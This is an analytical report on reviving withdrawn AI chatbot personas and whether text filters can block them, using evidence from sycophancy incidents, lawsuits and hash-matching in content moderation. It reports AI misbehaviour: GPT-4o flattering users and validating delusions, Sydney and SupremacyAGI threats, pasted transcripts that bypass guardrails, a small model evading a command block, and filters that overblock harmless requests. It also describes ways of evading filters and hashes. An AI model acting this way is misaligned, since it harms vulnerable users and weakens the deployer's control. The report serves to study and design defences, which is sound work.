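The essay borrows a trade-off from biology. A parasite that depends on long contact with its host does badly if the host collapses, whereas one that spreads through the environment can afford to be more destructive. By analogy, a persona in a long private relationship needs a user who can function. A persona that spreads by getting into training data only needs someone to upload its manifesto. The essay predicts four developments:

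1. Within about a year, distinct strains appear that specialise in different ways of spreading.
2. Features that help a persona survive a move between models, such as a wish for continuity, persist, while decoration such as spirals tends to change.
3. If companies suppress these personas, subtler versions appear within months.
4. Cases divide into mild ones that nobody hears about and severe ones that attract attention, with fewer in between.

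If the trade-off holds, a companion restored from a private file should on average do less harm than a persona from a seed passed around Reddit. A deployer with limited staff would then start with the shared seeds. But this is reasoning by analogy, and the three parasitologists who found the essay broadly sensible could vouch only for its biology. According to the essay itself, text can recombine far more freely than genes, and every few months companies replace the models these patterns depend on.

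It would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the same personas kept using several ways of spreading. Lopez's 2025 cases often combined several kinds of project, which already fit the theory poorly. It is now late 2026, and checking whether either condition holds would take a new count like hers.

### What OpenAI's records show

OpenAI accidentally gave GPT-4o a harmful trait in an update that reached all of the model's ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which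 had kept flattery in check.

The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. Two days later it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

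How much people liked a model was therefore a poor guide to whether it was good for them, and the same caution applies when users say that a revived companion helps them. The update can't have started the surge in Spiral cases, though, because the surge began about three weeks earlier. Lopez suspected that an update from March 27 started it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. If ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

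Those numbers are large, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people in any population are in crisis in a given week, and OpenAI published no comparison with people who don't use a chatbot. Cases this rare are also hard to measure. If the detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would make up 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points. The figures also cover all users, and presumably only a small fraction of them are reviving an old persona.

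### What studies of companion use have found

Studies of AI companions are closer to the typical revival, in which someone wants a familiar character back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies that link heavy use to loneliness, dependence and less contact with people, others that found reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. It also describes a survey of 404 regular users, in which the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity.

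A randomised trial can separate the effects of an AI companion from the traits of the people who seek one out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Companion users who wanted more social connection tended to see it as more human, and they reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

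This is the best evidence here that companions are not harmful in themselves. But a person who accepts a chatbot from a researcher for three weeks differs from someone who has talked to the same character for two years and rebuilds it after a company deletes it.

Some studies did find benefits. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. In structured mental health programmes, chatbots also lowered anxiety and improved well-being, especially for people who were lonelier or had less support. The same paper cites research on longer use, which found that loneliness led people to a companion that then drew them further from other people.

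*Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human interaction. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such findings, because people who are already struggling tend to use AI more heavily, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Dependence also makes changes in the character painful. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), people who had grown used to a particular kind of affection from their AI companions were hurt when the companions behaved differently. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Withdrawing the persona harms someone in that position, and a disappointing copy may do more harm.

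### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits that call GPT-4o a defective product. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written from the plaintiffs' side, reports that a California judicial body has coordinated such suits from several counties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which discussed eight of the suits. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

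The cases are still at an early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths. In August 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, which share much of their wording. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day.

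The plaintiffs in the state suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they weren't. They also cite some models' flattery and imitated emotion as evidence that the company was building dependence. Their cases concern ChatGPT as OpenAI supplied it. Even a complete win would show only how much harm the original could do. That would set a rough upper limit on the harm from a faithful copy of GPT-4o, but would provide little evidence of how faithful the copies are.

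### Harm to other people

A persona in a private chat can affect other people mainly through its user. One of the California suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A separate suit alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

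These are allegations about ChatGPT's ordinary behaviour, and neither involves a revived persona. If they are true, the danger to others came from ChatGPT agreeing with a frightened or violent person. The chatbot could not carry out SupremacyAGI's threats about drone armies, and users had often asked for such threats, although they and Sydney's insults look far more alarming than agreement. A filter built to catch menacing language could miss the warm, supportive replies described in these suits.

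The harm is more direct when a chatbot posts in public. Grok's antisemitic replies on X reached people who had never asked for a persona. Less seriously, Spiral users filled Reddit forums with their personas' writing until moderators removed it. CivAI reports that an OpenAI employee known as roon described receiving pleas to bring back GPT-4o that GPT-4o had clearly written.

### Losing control of the product

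A company can reasonably want to decide how its chatbot behaves, even when no one gets hurt. It may not want the chatbot to declare love to a customer or claim to be a different product. When a user pastes in a transcript to get that behavior, the damage is mostly to the company's image, and a screenshot may not show the pasted text. A hidden passage on a web page that brings back the persona is worse, because the user never chose the character and may trust what it says.

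Loss of control can also become a legal problem. Bernard and Hendrix note that the state complaints cite guardrails that are easy to bypass. If pasting an old conversation reliably switches off a model's protections, a plaintiff could use that as evidence, whatever the persona is called. That is a reason to make the protections hold up under pasted text, but it gives a company little reason to refuse a harmless character merely because the company has withdrawn it.

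### How much of the old persona comes back

A new model that reads GPT-4o's transcripts sees examples of GPT-4o's flattery but hasn't had the training that produced it. The examples may still bring some of the flattery back, since OpenAI saw cases in which a user's saved memories made GPT-4o's flattery worse. But the new model's own tendencies may counteract this.

OpenAI's tests suggest how much the underlying model matters. The company reports that clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on psychosis and similar emergencies, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These figures are approximate because the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

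A newer model isn't necessarily safer. On OpenAI's automated test of hard mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended only 27% of the time, against 92% for the October version. Someone who pasted in the same transcript two months later could therefore have reached a much more careful model. OpenAI also says that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, which are a known weak point and which a pasted transcript creates at once. But OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these tests included a transcript written in another model's voice.

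The evidence on actual transfers comes from users. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described passing transcripts between models during a manic episode that lasted about three months. To save space, they had the AI condense itself into a short "personality sigil". They said this restored the same persona on GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Kimi and earlier versions of Claude. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, reportedly drifted back to normal. This is one person's judgement, partly formed during the episode, but it suggests that the same text can affect models differently.

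Another commenter asked how much information a seed carries. Perhaps most models can already produce a Spiral persona, and the seed only triggers it. If so, the resulting character depends more on the model and the user than on the seed, and calling it a revival overstates its resemblance to the earlier one. A long transcript of a particular companion presumably carries much more information.

A weak imitation of a withdrawn persona may lack whatever caused the harm, but it can also lose something that protected the user. Yezi's rebuilt companion, for example, stopped giving bedtime reminders. A revived persona's safety therefore needs to be measured separately from its resemblance to the original.

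An experiment could provide both. Researchers would collect transcripts, with their owners' consent, from several GPT-4o companions, a few Spiral personas and Sydney. They would give each transcript to several current models and have simulated users continue the conversation. For comparison, the same simulated users would talk to each model with no transcript, and with an equally long transcript of an ordinary assistant. The second comparison would show whether length alone weakens the protections.

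Judges who didn't know which model they were reading would score the replies for endorsing false beliefs, discouraging contact with other people or mishandling a crisis. They would also score helpful behaviour, such as encouraging sleep or suggesting that the user call a friend. People who had known the original persona would separately rate how closely the replies resembled it.

The simulated users would need to vary, because testing with only one type could make the same model look safe or dangerous, depending on the type chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on Spiral-Bench, a test in which another AI plays an over-eager seeker who drifts into delusion, but did well on tests by the researcher Tim Hua, in which the simulated users were under obvious stress.

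None of the studies described here ran this comparison. The closest is probably Lu and colleagues' test of activation capping, but it used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, while most companion transcripts consist of ordinary affection and daily routine. Researchers who want to include GPT-4o in the comparison will need to run it before the model leaves the API in January 2027.

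## Whether matching keeps up with altered copies

A text filter prevents little of the harm from revived personas if people can get past it by changing a few words. Platforms that screen pictures and video have dealt with altered copies for years. Their record is fairly good, partly because an altered video still has to show the same event, a limit that persona text mostly lacks.

### The Christchurch video

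On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Sonderby (2019) gave the company's account in *Update on New Zealand*. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it, and by then someone had posted a link to a copy on the forum 8chan. Facebook hashed the original so its systems could find similar videos automatically. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload.

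The 80% success rate covers only the 1.5 million copies that Facebook found, so the true rate was lower by an unknown amount.

In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen wrote that about 300,000 copies of the video got past Facebook's detection because there were so many different versions. A core group kept uploading new edits designed to defeat detection. Many other people changed the video unintentionally by filming a television or recording their screen, and websites re-cut it to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began matching the soundtrack, which caught some videos whose images had changed too much for visual matching.

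Still, 1.5 million copies of about 800 versions is an average of nearly 1,900 copies per version. The spread was surely very uneven, so listing one popular version probably stopped many thousands of uploads. New versions also seem to have become rarer. Seven weeks after the attack, Facebook had hashed 900 different videos, according to SouthGATV's *Seven weeks later, videos of New Zealand attack still circulating on Facebook*, a reprint of a CNN report. But the report also describes a few edited copies that were still getting through because they matched none of the 900.

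GIFCT's counter-terrorism database shows how long this work goes on. GIFCT reports that the database held 90,772 hashes labelled Christchurch at the end of 2025. It already held 6,652 for an attack near Moscow that the attacker had streamed on December 16. These figures count hashes, not versions. During the year the whole database grew by about 123,500 hashes, while the number of distinct items barely changed. Companies may mostly have been adding new hashes of familiar material, although deletions could also have hidden some new items. In its report on 2024, GIFCT (2025) took the hashes added for particular attacks as a sign that people were still sharing new versions to evade detection.

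### Tests with deliberate edits

Most of the people who shared the Christchurch video were not trying to defeat a hash. Researchers have tested what happens when someone is.

In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) studied NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to check photos on people's own devices before they were uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture's main features into a 96-bit hash. The researchers extracted the network from a Mac and found that slight changes to a picture, including some standard image edits, could prevent a match. Changes could also cause false matches. In a test on 10,000 pictures, the researchers managed to alter about 90% so that each had the same hash as an unrelated picture on a stand-in blocklist of dog photos.

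An attacker who doesn't have a copy of the system has a harder job. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash using only their output hashes. They limited how much each picture could visibly change and allowed about 5,000 tries per picture. Across 100 pictures, no attack succeeded against PDQ more than 1% of the time, but the best attack succeeded 28% of the time against NeuralHash and 92% of the time against PhotoDNA. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that all three systems were robust.

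They also counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's digits. PDQ's recommended threshold is 30 digits out of 256, or about 12%, so some of the attacks counted as failures might have escaped a real PDQ matcher.

Defences are improving. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight neural-network hashes. On average, attackers who knew everything about the system succeeded 98.6% of the time, and attackers without access to its inner workings succeeded 20.6% of the time. The researchers then changed the matching procedure to compare many slightly noisy copies of the two pictures and take the majority result. They also imperceptibly adjusted each original before publication to make later copies easier to recognise. Together, these measures cut the success rates to 11.8% and 1.3% respectively.

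A persona filter could probably use some version of the majority vote, but not adjust the originals, because Sydney's transcripts have been on other people's computers since 2023.

These results do support keeping a filter private. A chatbot's filter can run on the deployer's servers, so users see only whether the chatbot refuses. Users still learn from each refusal that a particular wording failed, and they can try another. But the deployer can limit attempts and can easily notice an account that submits twenty slightly different versions of the same passage in an hour.

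### Why text is harder

An edited copy of the Christchurch video is useful to the person sharing it only if viewers can still see the attack, so it still contains something a matcher can find. Persona text, however, only has to make a model take on the character, and a summary, translation or description may do that as well as the transcript.

People already make altered copies even when there is no filter to avoid. Examples include Yezi's condensed chat log, the short "sigil" that one user carried between models, and the instructions that Claude can write from a user's old conversations. A matcher with the complete original transcripts would probably miss all three.

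Word matching fails on translations because a Spanish version of a Sydney transcript shares almost no word sequences with the English one, however long it is. An embedding model trained on several languages might still catch the translation, but it could also produce more false matches. Text is also easier to alter than video. A chatbot can summarise or translate a transcript in seconds, whereas re-cutting a 17-minute video takes software and some time.

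However, rewriting can lose what the user wanted. Someone who misses a particular companion wants it to remember a running joke or the name of their dog, and a short summary leaves most of that out. Sydney can be brought back with less text, because later models probably know the character already. So the most famous personas, which are the easiest to put on a list, are also the easiest to bring back with text that isn't on it.

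Private companions pose a more basic problem for matching, because the original may never have been listed. PhotoDNA works because thousands of people share the same picture, but the transcript of one person's GPT-4o companion may exist only in that person's account. OpenAI could in theory hash all its old GPT-4o conversations, but the list would then include enormous numbers of chats about recipes and spreadsheets, and matching against it would flag people for continuing their own work. In practice, known-text matching can cover only material that people have published or passed around, such as famous transcripts, seeds and persona files.

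### What favours the matcher

Shared material is easier to match because most people don't bother to alter what they repost. Squire, in *Digital Threat Report*, traced videos of the Christchurch attack and two later ones for the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that monitors extremism. The study used Pex, a commercial tool that finds copies of video and audio on more than 20 platforms, and found over 12,000 copies of the Christchurch video from the first day. Most of the videos people posted in the days after each attack were direct copies, though some were shorter or had a news channel's logo on them.

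This probably overstates how much copying was exact, since a matching tool misses copies that have been altered too much for it to recognise. Pex is designed to handle distorted files and can recognise clips as short as a second, so the bias may be small.

More elaborate versions appeared over the years, including songs that sampled the attacks and recreations inside video games. Yet about five years after Christchurch, many of the copies still online were unedited. X, formerly Twitter, told Squire's team that the 13 videos they had reported broke no rules, then removed 12 of them when the team asked for comment. X also left GIFCT in 2025. Many of these copies survived because companies weren't looking for them or didn't act, rather than because their technology failed.

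Persona text probably spreads in a similar way, as the SupremacyAGI prompt did on Reddit. Someone merely curious about Sydney may give up if the first prompt they find doesn't work, but a person trying to recover a companion of two years is more likely to keep trying, so a filter would mostly stop the people who care least.

Names and symbols also tend to survive rewriting. Someone who paraphrases a persona file will usually keep the character's name, because they want the model to answer to it. Spiral texts repeat the same few images, such as spirals and recursion. Matching could use these names and images, much as Facebook matched a video's soundtrack when the pictures had changed.

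Matching by soundtrack also produces false matches. The Christchurch gunman played five songs during the attack, and Squire's team had to discard more than 50,000 matches to unrelated videos with the same music. A persona's name can cause the same problem. Sydney is also a city, and even a rule that requires "Sydney", "Bing" and a wish to be alive would flag most articles about the chatbot. Symbols can also change, as *Persona Parasitology* predicts for spirals, and blocking a symbol would give people a reason to stop using it.

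### When the words go and the manner stays

Two studies from 2026 examined what language models do when someone forbids particular strings. Both are relevant to whether removing words also removes the behaviour behind them, though neither involved a filter on persona text.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a companion chatbot called Lita that ran for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. Lita's writing was too poetic in early trials, so its instructions banned poetic expression and listed nine expressions to avoid. The ban covered Lita's messages but not the private notes it wrote about itself.

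The listed expressions appeared in about 1% of Lita's messages, compared with 17.4% of the notes. But after adjusting for message length, Lita used words about the senses a little over twice as often as the participants did. Words about sound appeared in 18.2% of the messages Lita sent unprompted and in 3.5% of the participants' messages. One participant remarked on Lita's fixation with sound.

The notes used sensory words about twice as often as the messages, so the ban may still have reduced the poetic manner. This is uncertain because private notes are a different kind of writing from chat messages, and the researchers had no version of Lita that chatted without the ban. They also tested only one model in one language. Still, banning nine expressions removed them much more thoroughly than it removed the style. A filter that looks for Sydney's best-known lines could have the same weakness.

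The other study is more favorable to blocking. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, examined small models acting as agents, which complete tasks by sending commands to software. When a command failed, the models often sent it again. In a trial of one model on 24 tasks, 31% of failed commands were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Gumaan then prevented the model from writing any command that had already failed, and the figure fell to 8%. A count that ignored cosmetic differences, such as the order of a command's parts, fell by the same amount, so the model was mostly not evading the block by making trivial changes.

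The model sometimes did something close to that, though. In one run it repeated the same faulty command with pieces of the error message attached, so the program counted each attempt as new. The model completed 42% of tasks both with and without the block.

Gumaan also tried deleting the failed command from the conversation, so that the model had nothing to copy. Exact repeats rose to 80%. The model was back in the situation that had produced the mistake, and it repeated the mistake partly because it always chose its most likely next word, which most chatbots don't do. The model was also very small, with half a billion parameters. But the distinction between copying and working something out afresh applies to personas too. Blocking a transcript prevents a model from copying Sydney's lines, but a model that already knows the character can write new ones.

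### Recognising a manner instead of a text

A deployer can try to detect the style directly. As a rough example, a detector could use Lita's habit of mentioning sounds by checking 20 messages and flagging the writer if at least three contain a word about sound. If the messages are independent, the figures from Ikeda and Ishikawa imply that the detector would flag Lita about 73% of the time and a participant about 3% of the time. With a single message, it could hardly tell them apart.

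Real detectors use many features and should do much better than this example. Even so, style takes a fair amount of text to show, so a detector will do better with a long transcript, or with a chatbot's replies over a whole conversation, than with a 160-word seed. A 3% error rate would also be far too high for a service with hundreds of millions of users. And the example is easier than a deployer's task, which is to tell a withdrawn persona from other chatbot writing and from fiction, rather than from office workers' short messages.

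Training data is easier to get for text than it was for Facebook's videos. Rosen said the company's AI missed the Christchurch livestream partly because such systems need many thousands of examples, and such videos are rare. A deployer that wants thousands of passages in Sydney's manner can ask a language model to write them, in as many languages as it needs. Harmless lookalikes are still hard to tell apart from the real thing. Facebook worried about flagging video games that resemble shootings, and a deployer could similarly flag a short story about a lovesick computer.

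Persona vectors might avoid some of these problems, since activation along a neediness vector could rise whether the transcript was in English or Spanish. But it would also rise for needy characters unrelated to Sydney.

### Characters that users make again

Companion platforms face a related problem because users can create another character after the platform deletes one. On Character.AI, one bot based on Sewell Setzer III was still up after three others had been removed. Someone may have made it after the removals, or the company may have missed it.

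Ordinary matching suits bots of real people well because, like the Christchurch video, they have to be recognisable. Whoever makes one wants other users to know who it is, so they give it the person's name and usually a photograph. Matching will still catch some innocent people who share the name, so a moderator needs to check each match.

A private companion doesn't need to keep its original name. Yezi could have given hers any name and still known who he was. She also rebuilt him on a different company's app, where the original service's filter could not check him. To block characters like hers, the new service would have to recognise a personality it had never hosted from a description its user had just written.

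Removal has to be continuous even when a company cooperates, because people repost the videos. Squire's team reported six copies of the Christchurch video to Vimeo, which removed them all within a day. A few months later the team found ten more, two of them in the video game style, and Vimeo removed those too.

### How to measure what a matcher catches

A well-built matcher should catch nearly every exact copy of a listed text, and most copies of a long passage with a few words changed. It will probably catch some close paraphrases, depending on how many false alarms the deployer will accept. It will probably miss most summaries and descriptions, and word matching will miss translations. A matcher can't detect a private transcript that was never listed.

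A deployer could check these expectations with fairly little effort. It would start with a few hundred listed texts, including Sydney transcripts, shared seeds and persona files. For each, it would prepare an exact copy, a lightly edited copy, a paraphrase, a summary, and translations into several languages. People should write some of the altered versions, since a matcher might do unusually well or badly on a model's paraphrases.

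The next step is to find out which versions still work. Researchers would give each one to the chatbot with the filter off, and judges would decide whether the persona came back. A translation that no longer produces Sydney isn't a failure if the filter misses it. For each kind of alteration, the figure that matters is

recall = working versions that the filter flags ÷ all working versions

A filter can catch every altered copy by flagging everything, so the researchers should compare recall only after setting each filter to flag the same small share of ordinary conversations, fiction and journalism, perhaps one in 10,000. With 300 working versions of one kind, a measured recall of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, or more if many of the versions came from the same original.

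The overall result also depends on what people paste, which can change once the filter is on. The numbers below are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Version | Recall | Share of attempts at launch | Share after users adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 99% | 80% | 30% |
| Lightly edited | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Paraphrased or summarised | 30% | 7% | 35% |
| Translated | 20% | 3% | 15% |
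| All attempts | | 91% caught | 61% caught |

The filter is equally good in both cases, but the share of attempts it lets through more than quadruples after users adapt, so a deployer would want to repeat the count a few months after launch. A log of blocked prompts would not be enough because, like Facebook's figure of 1.5 million, it omits whatever was missed. To find the misses, the deployer would have to sample conversations in which the chatbot had begun to sound like the withdrawn character, then check what the user had given it.

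## What wrong blocks cost, and which responses cost less

Loosening a matcher to catch more altered copies also makes it flag more people who aren't trying to revive a persona. Some will have pasted text that only resembles a listed text, and others will have pasted a listed text word for word to discuss it.

### Quoting a persona and asking for it

A mother who finds her son's conversations with an AI companion might paste them into a chatbot and ask whether she should worry. A journalist might paste a Sydney transcript to check a quotation, a moderator might need a persona file translated, and a novelist might ask how the character builds its sentences. A text matcher would correctly flag the persona text in all four cases, but blocking them would be a mistake because none of these users asked the model to adopt the persona.

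Philosophers of language similarly distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Sydney is in Australia" uses the name, whereas "'Sydney' has six letters" mentions it. When a user pastes in a transcript, the difference often depends on a few words they add. A user who writes "When did her tone change?" wants the text interpreted, while one who writes "Carry on from where we stopped" wants it performed. A matcher that only compares the pasted pages with a list ignores those words.

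A classifier could consider the whole message, but some people paste a transcript with no instruction, or ask for a summary first and ask the model to play the persona ten messages later. The model's reply is better evidence, because if the model discusses the persona in its own voice, the persona has not returned, whatever the user pasted. A deployer could therefore check the reply whenever the filter flags the input, and intervene only if the reply is in character. Flagged conversations would run slightly slower, but most people who were only quoting the persona would never notice the filter.

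A quoted transcript might still pull the model toward the character. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message predicted fairly well how assistant-like the next reply would be, so a question about the transcript should help keep the model in its usual role. But they didn't test pasted transcripts.

Fiction is harder to classify. If a novelist asks for a scene in which a jealous chatbot argues with its owner in Sydney's manner, the model has to write Sydney's lines, and a check of the output would probably flag them. Whether blocking them is a mistake depends on why the deployer withdrew the persona. Threats in a scene are aimed at a fictional owner, so they don't frighten the user as Sydney's did.

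### Why most flags can be wrong

As an illustration, suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and in 1,000 of them someone is trying to revive a listed persona. A detector catches 90% of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It raises 900 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 0.9%.

The detector makes a mistake in only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are about 100,000 harmless conversations for every real attempt. In general,

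precision = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of conversations that are real attempts, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. When attempts are rare, half the flags are right if f is about r × p, which here is nine in a million.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Wrong flags a day | Correct flags a day | Precision |
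|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags no more than one in a million harmless conversations, the rate in the last row, a deployer would have to run it on about three million of them without a single wrong flag.

An exact match on a long passage could plausibly reach that rate for unrelated text, but it would also flag people who quote the passage. Suppose another 3,000 people a day paste a listed text to discuss it, and the detector flags 90% of them. That adds 2,700 wrong flags, and precision falls from 90% to about 24%. A better matcher would make this slightly worse, since it would recognise more of the quotations. The number of people quoting would also jump whenever a persona was in the news.

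### Copyright claims on YouTube

For years, YouTube's Content ID system has automatically compared uploads with reference files from copyright holders and filed a claim for each match. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that claims rose 14% in a year. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the year's claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. They therefore overturned about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

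The true error rate is probably higher, because many people with a good case don't dispute. The digital rights group EFF, writing about YouTube's figures for the first half of 2021, reported that creators were afraid to dispute claims. A failed dispute can lead to a formal removal request, which can lead to a copyright strike, and a creator with enough strikes can lose their channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim and lost most or all of the direct income from the videos.

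YouTube's figures also suggest that people give up early. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* shows that uploaders lost 1.4 million disputes over claims from the second half of 2023 and appealed only 6% of them. Yet 54% of all appeals succeeded, a figure that includes appeals from uploaders who skipped the dispute stage. Some uploaders who didn't appeal may have had little reason to. In 2025, copyright holders responded to over 90% of claims by taking the video's advertising revenue rather than removing the video.

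Some successful disputes may have involved valid claims, which would inflate the 0.35% figure, because a dispute counts as successful if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. Even so, 0.35% looks closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the error rate. Chatbot users would probably dispute even less often, since rewording a failed prompt or opening a competitor's app takes less time than complaining.

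Some of the worst mistakes come from the list rather than the matching. Google describes a news channel that submitted public domain NASA footage to Content ID as though the channel owned it. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the same footage, including NASA's. A persona list could go wrong in the same way. If a listed transcript includes a newspaper article that the user pasted into the chat, and the deployer splits the transcript into short passages for matching, anyone who later pastes that article will trigger the filter.

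### Abuse images in Europe

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects error figures from companies that scan messages for child sexual abuse. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, an error rate of 0.54%, down from 1.14% in 2023. The error rate at Yubo, a social app, was 13% in 2024, down from 20% in 2023. Yubo's figure covers new images and grooming, which can't be matched against a list of known material, so the app has to use classifiers. A persona filter would probably have a similar gap in error rates between its exact matches and its guesses about paraphrases.

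Meta later restored 0.12% of the material it acted on. That rate mostly leaves out mistakes nobody challenged, and it isn't directly comparable with Google's higher rate, which measures something different.

The Commission also cites an estimate that PhotoDNA produces at most one false positive in 50 billion. That estimate presumably describes how often harmless images match, whereas Google's 0.54% is the share of flags that were wrong, so the two don't conflict. These measures are easy to confuse. The Commission itself writes that the child safety organisation Thorn can set its classifier to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Both figures can be true only if roughly one scanned item in ten is abuse material. Microsoft identified about 2.7 such items per million processed in 2024. If abuse material were that rare everywhere, more than 99% of the flags from a classifier with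 a 0.1% false positive rate would be wrong.

A correct match can also lead to the wrong consequence. According to a Bundestag paper, Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 tips from the American clearing house for such reports in 2024. The BKA classed 106,353 of them, or 52%, as criminally relevant under German law. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that the share had barely changed by June 2026 and calls the remaining tips false reports. That label may understate the accuracy of the matching, because a system can identify an image correctly even if sharing it broke no German law, but the police still received people's private pictures.

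Each organisation that receives a flag may assume that someone else has checked it. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the German federal criminal police (BKA) accused a hosting company of distributing child abuse material. The material was two legal YouTube videos, which the police had evidently not watched. They admitted the mistake only after Meister's publication asked about it.

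The best-known individual case, which Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in August 2022, involves a San Francisco father whom the paper called Mark. A nurse asked for photographs of his toddler's swollen groin before a video appointment. Mark took them on his phone, which copied them to Google's servers, and a doctor prescribed antibiotics. The photographs were new, so no hash list could have contained them, but a Google classifier flagged them as possible abuse. Two days after taking them, Mark lost his Google account, including his email and stored photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google ran his mobile service. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

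Such cases may be rare, and abuse images are so harmful that a company may reasonably accept some mistakes to catch them. That argument is much weaker for a persona transcript, which is legal to own and usually contains nothing worse than flattery of its owner.

### How often AI safety filters refuse

AI companies seldom publish false positive rates for their filters, because they would first have to find out which flags were wrong. They are more likely to publish the share of traffic a filter refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer filter against requests for help with weapons refused 0.05% of traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier one. Both figures include correct refusals, so the share of harmless traffic refused must be about the same or lower. In the illustration above, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 50,000 flags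 a day. With only 1,000 real attempts, at least 98% of those flags would be wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, showed how a broader filter affects ordinary users. Its classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When they flag a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though a session can contain many messages and some of the switches were surely justified.

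Many users thought the filter had blocked harmless requests. A news report, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected complaints about blocked greetings and a refusal to edit the résumé of an application security architect. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. These anecdotes can't establish how often the filter wrongly blocks requests, but they are consistent with a filter that relies too heavily on vocabulary.

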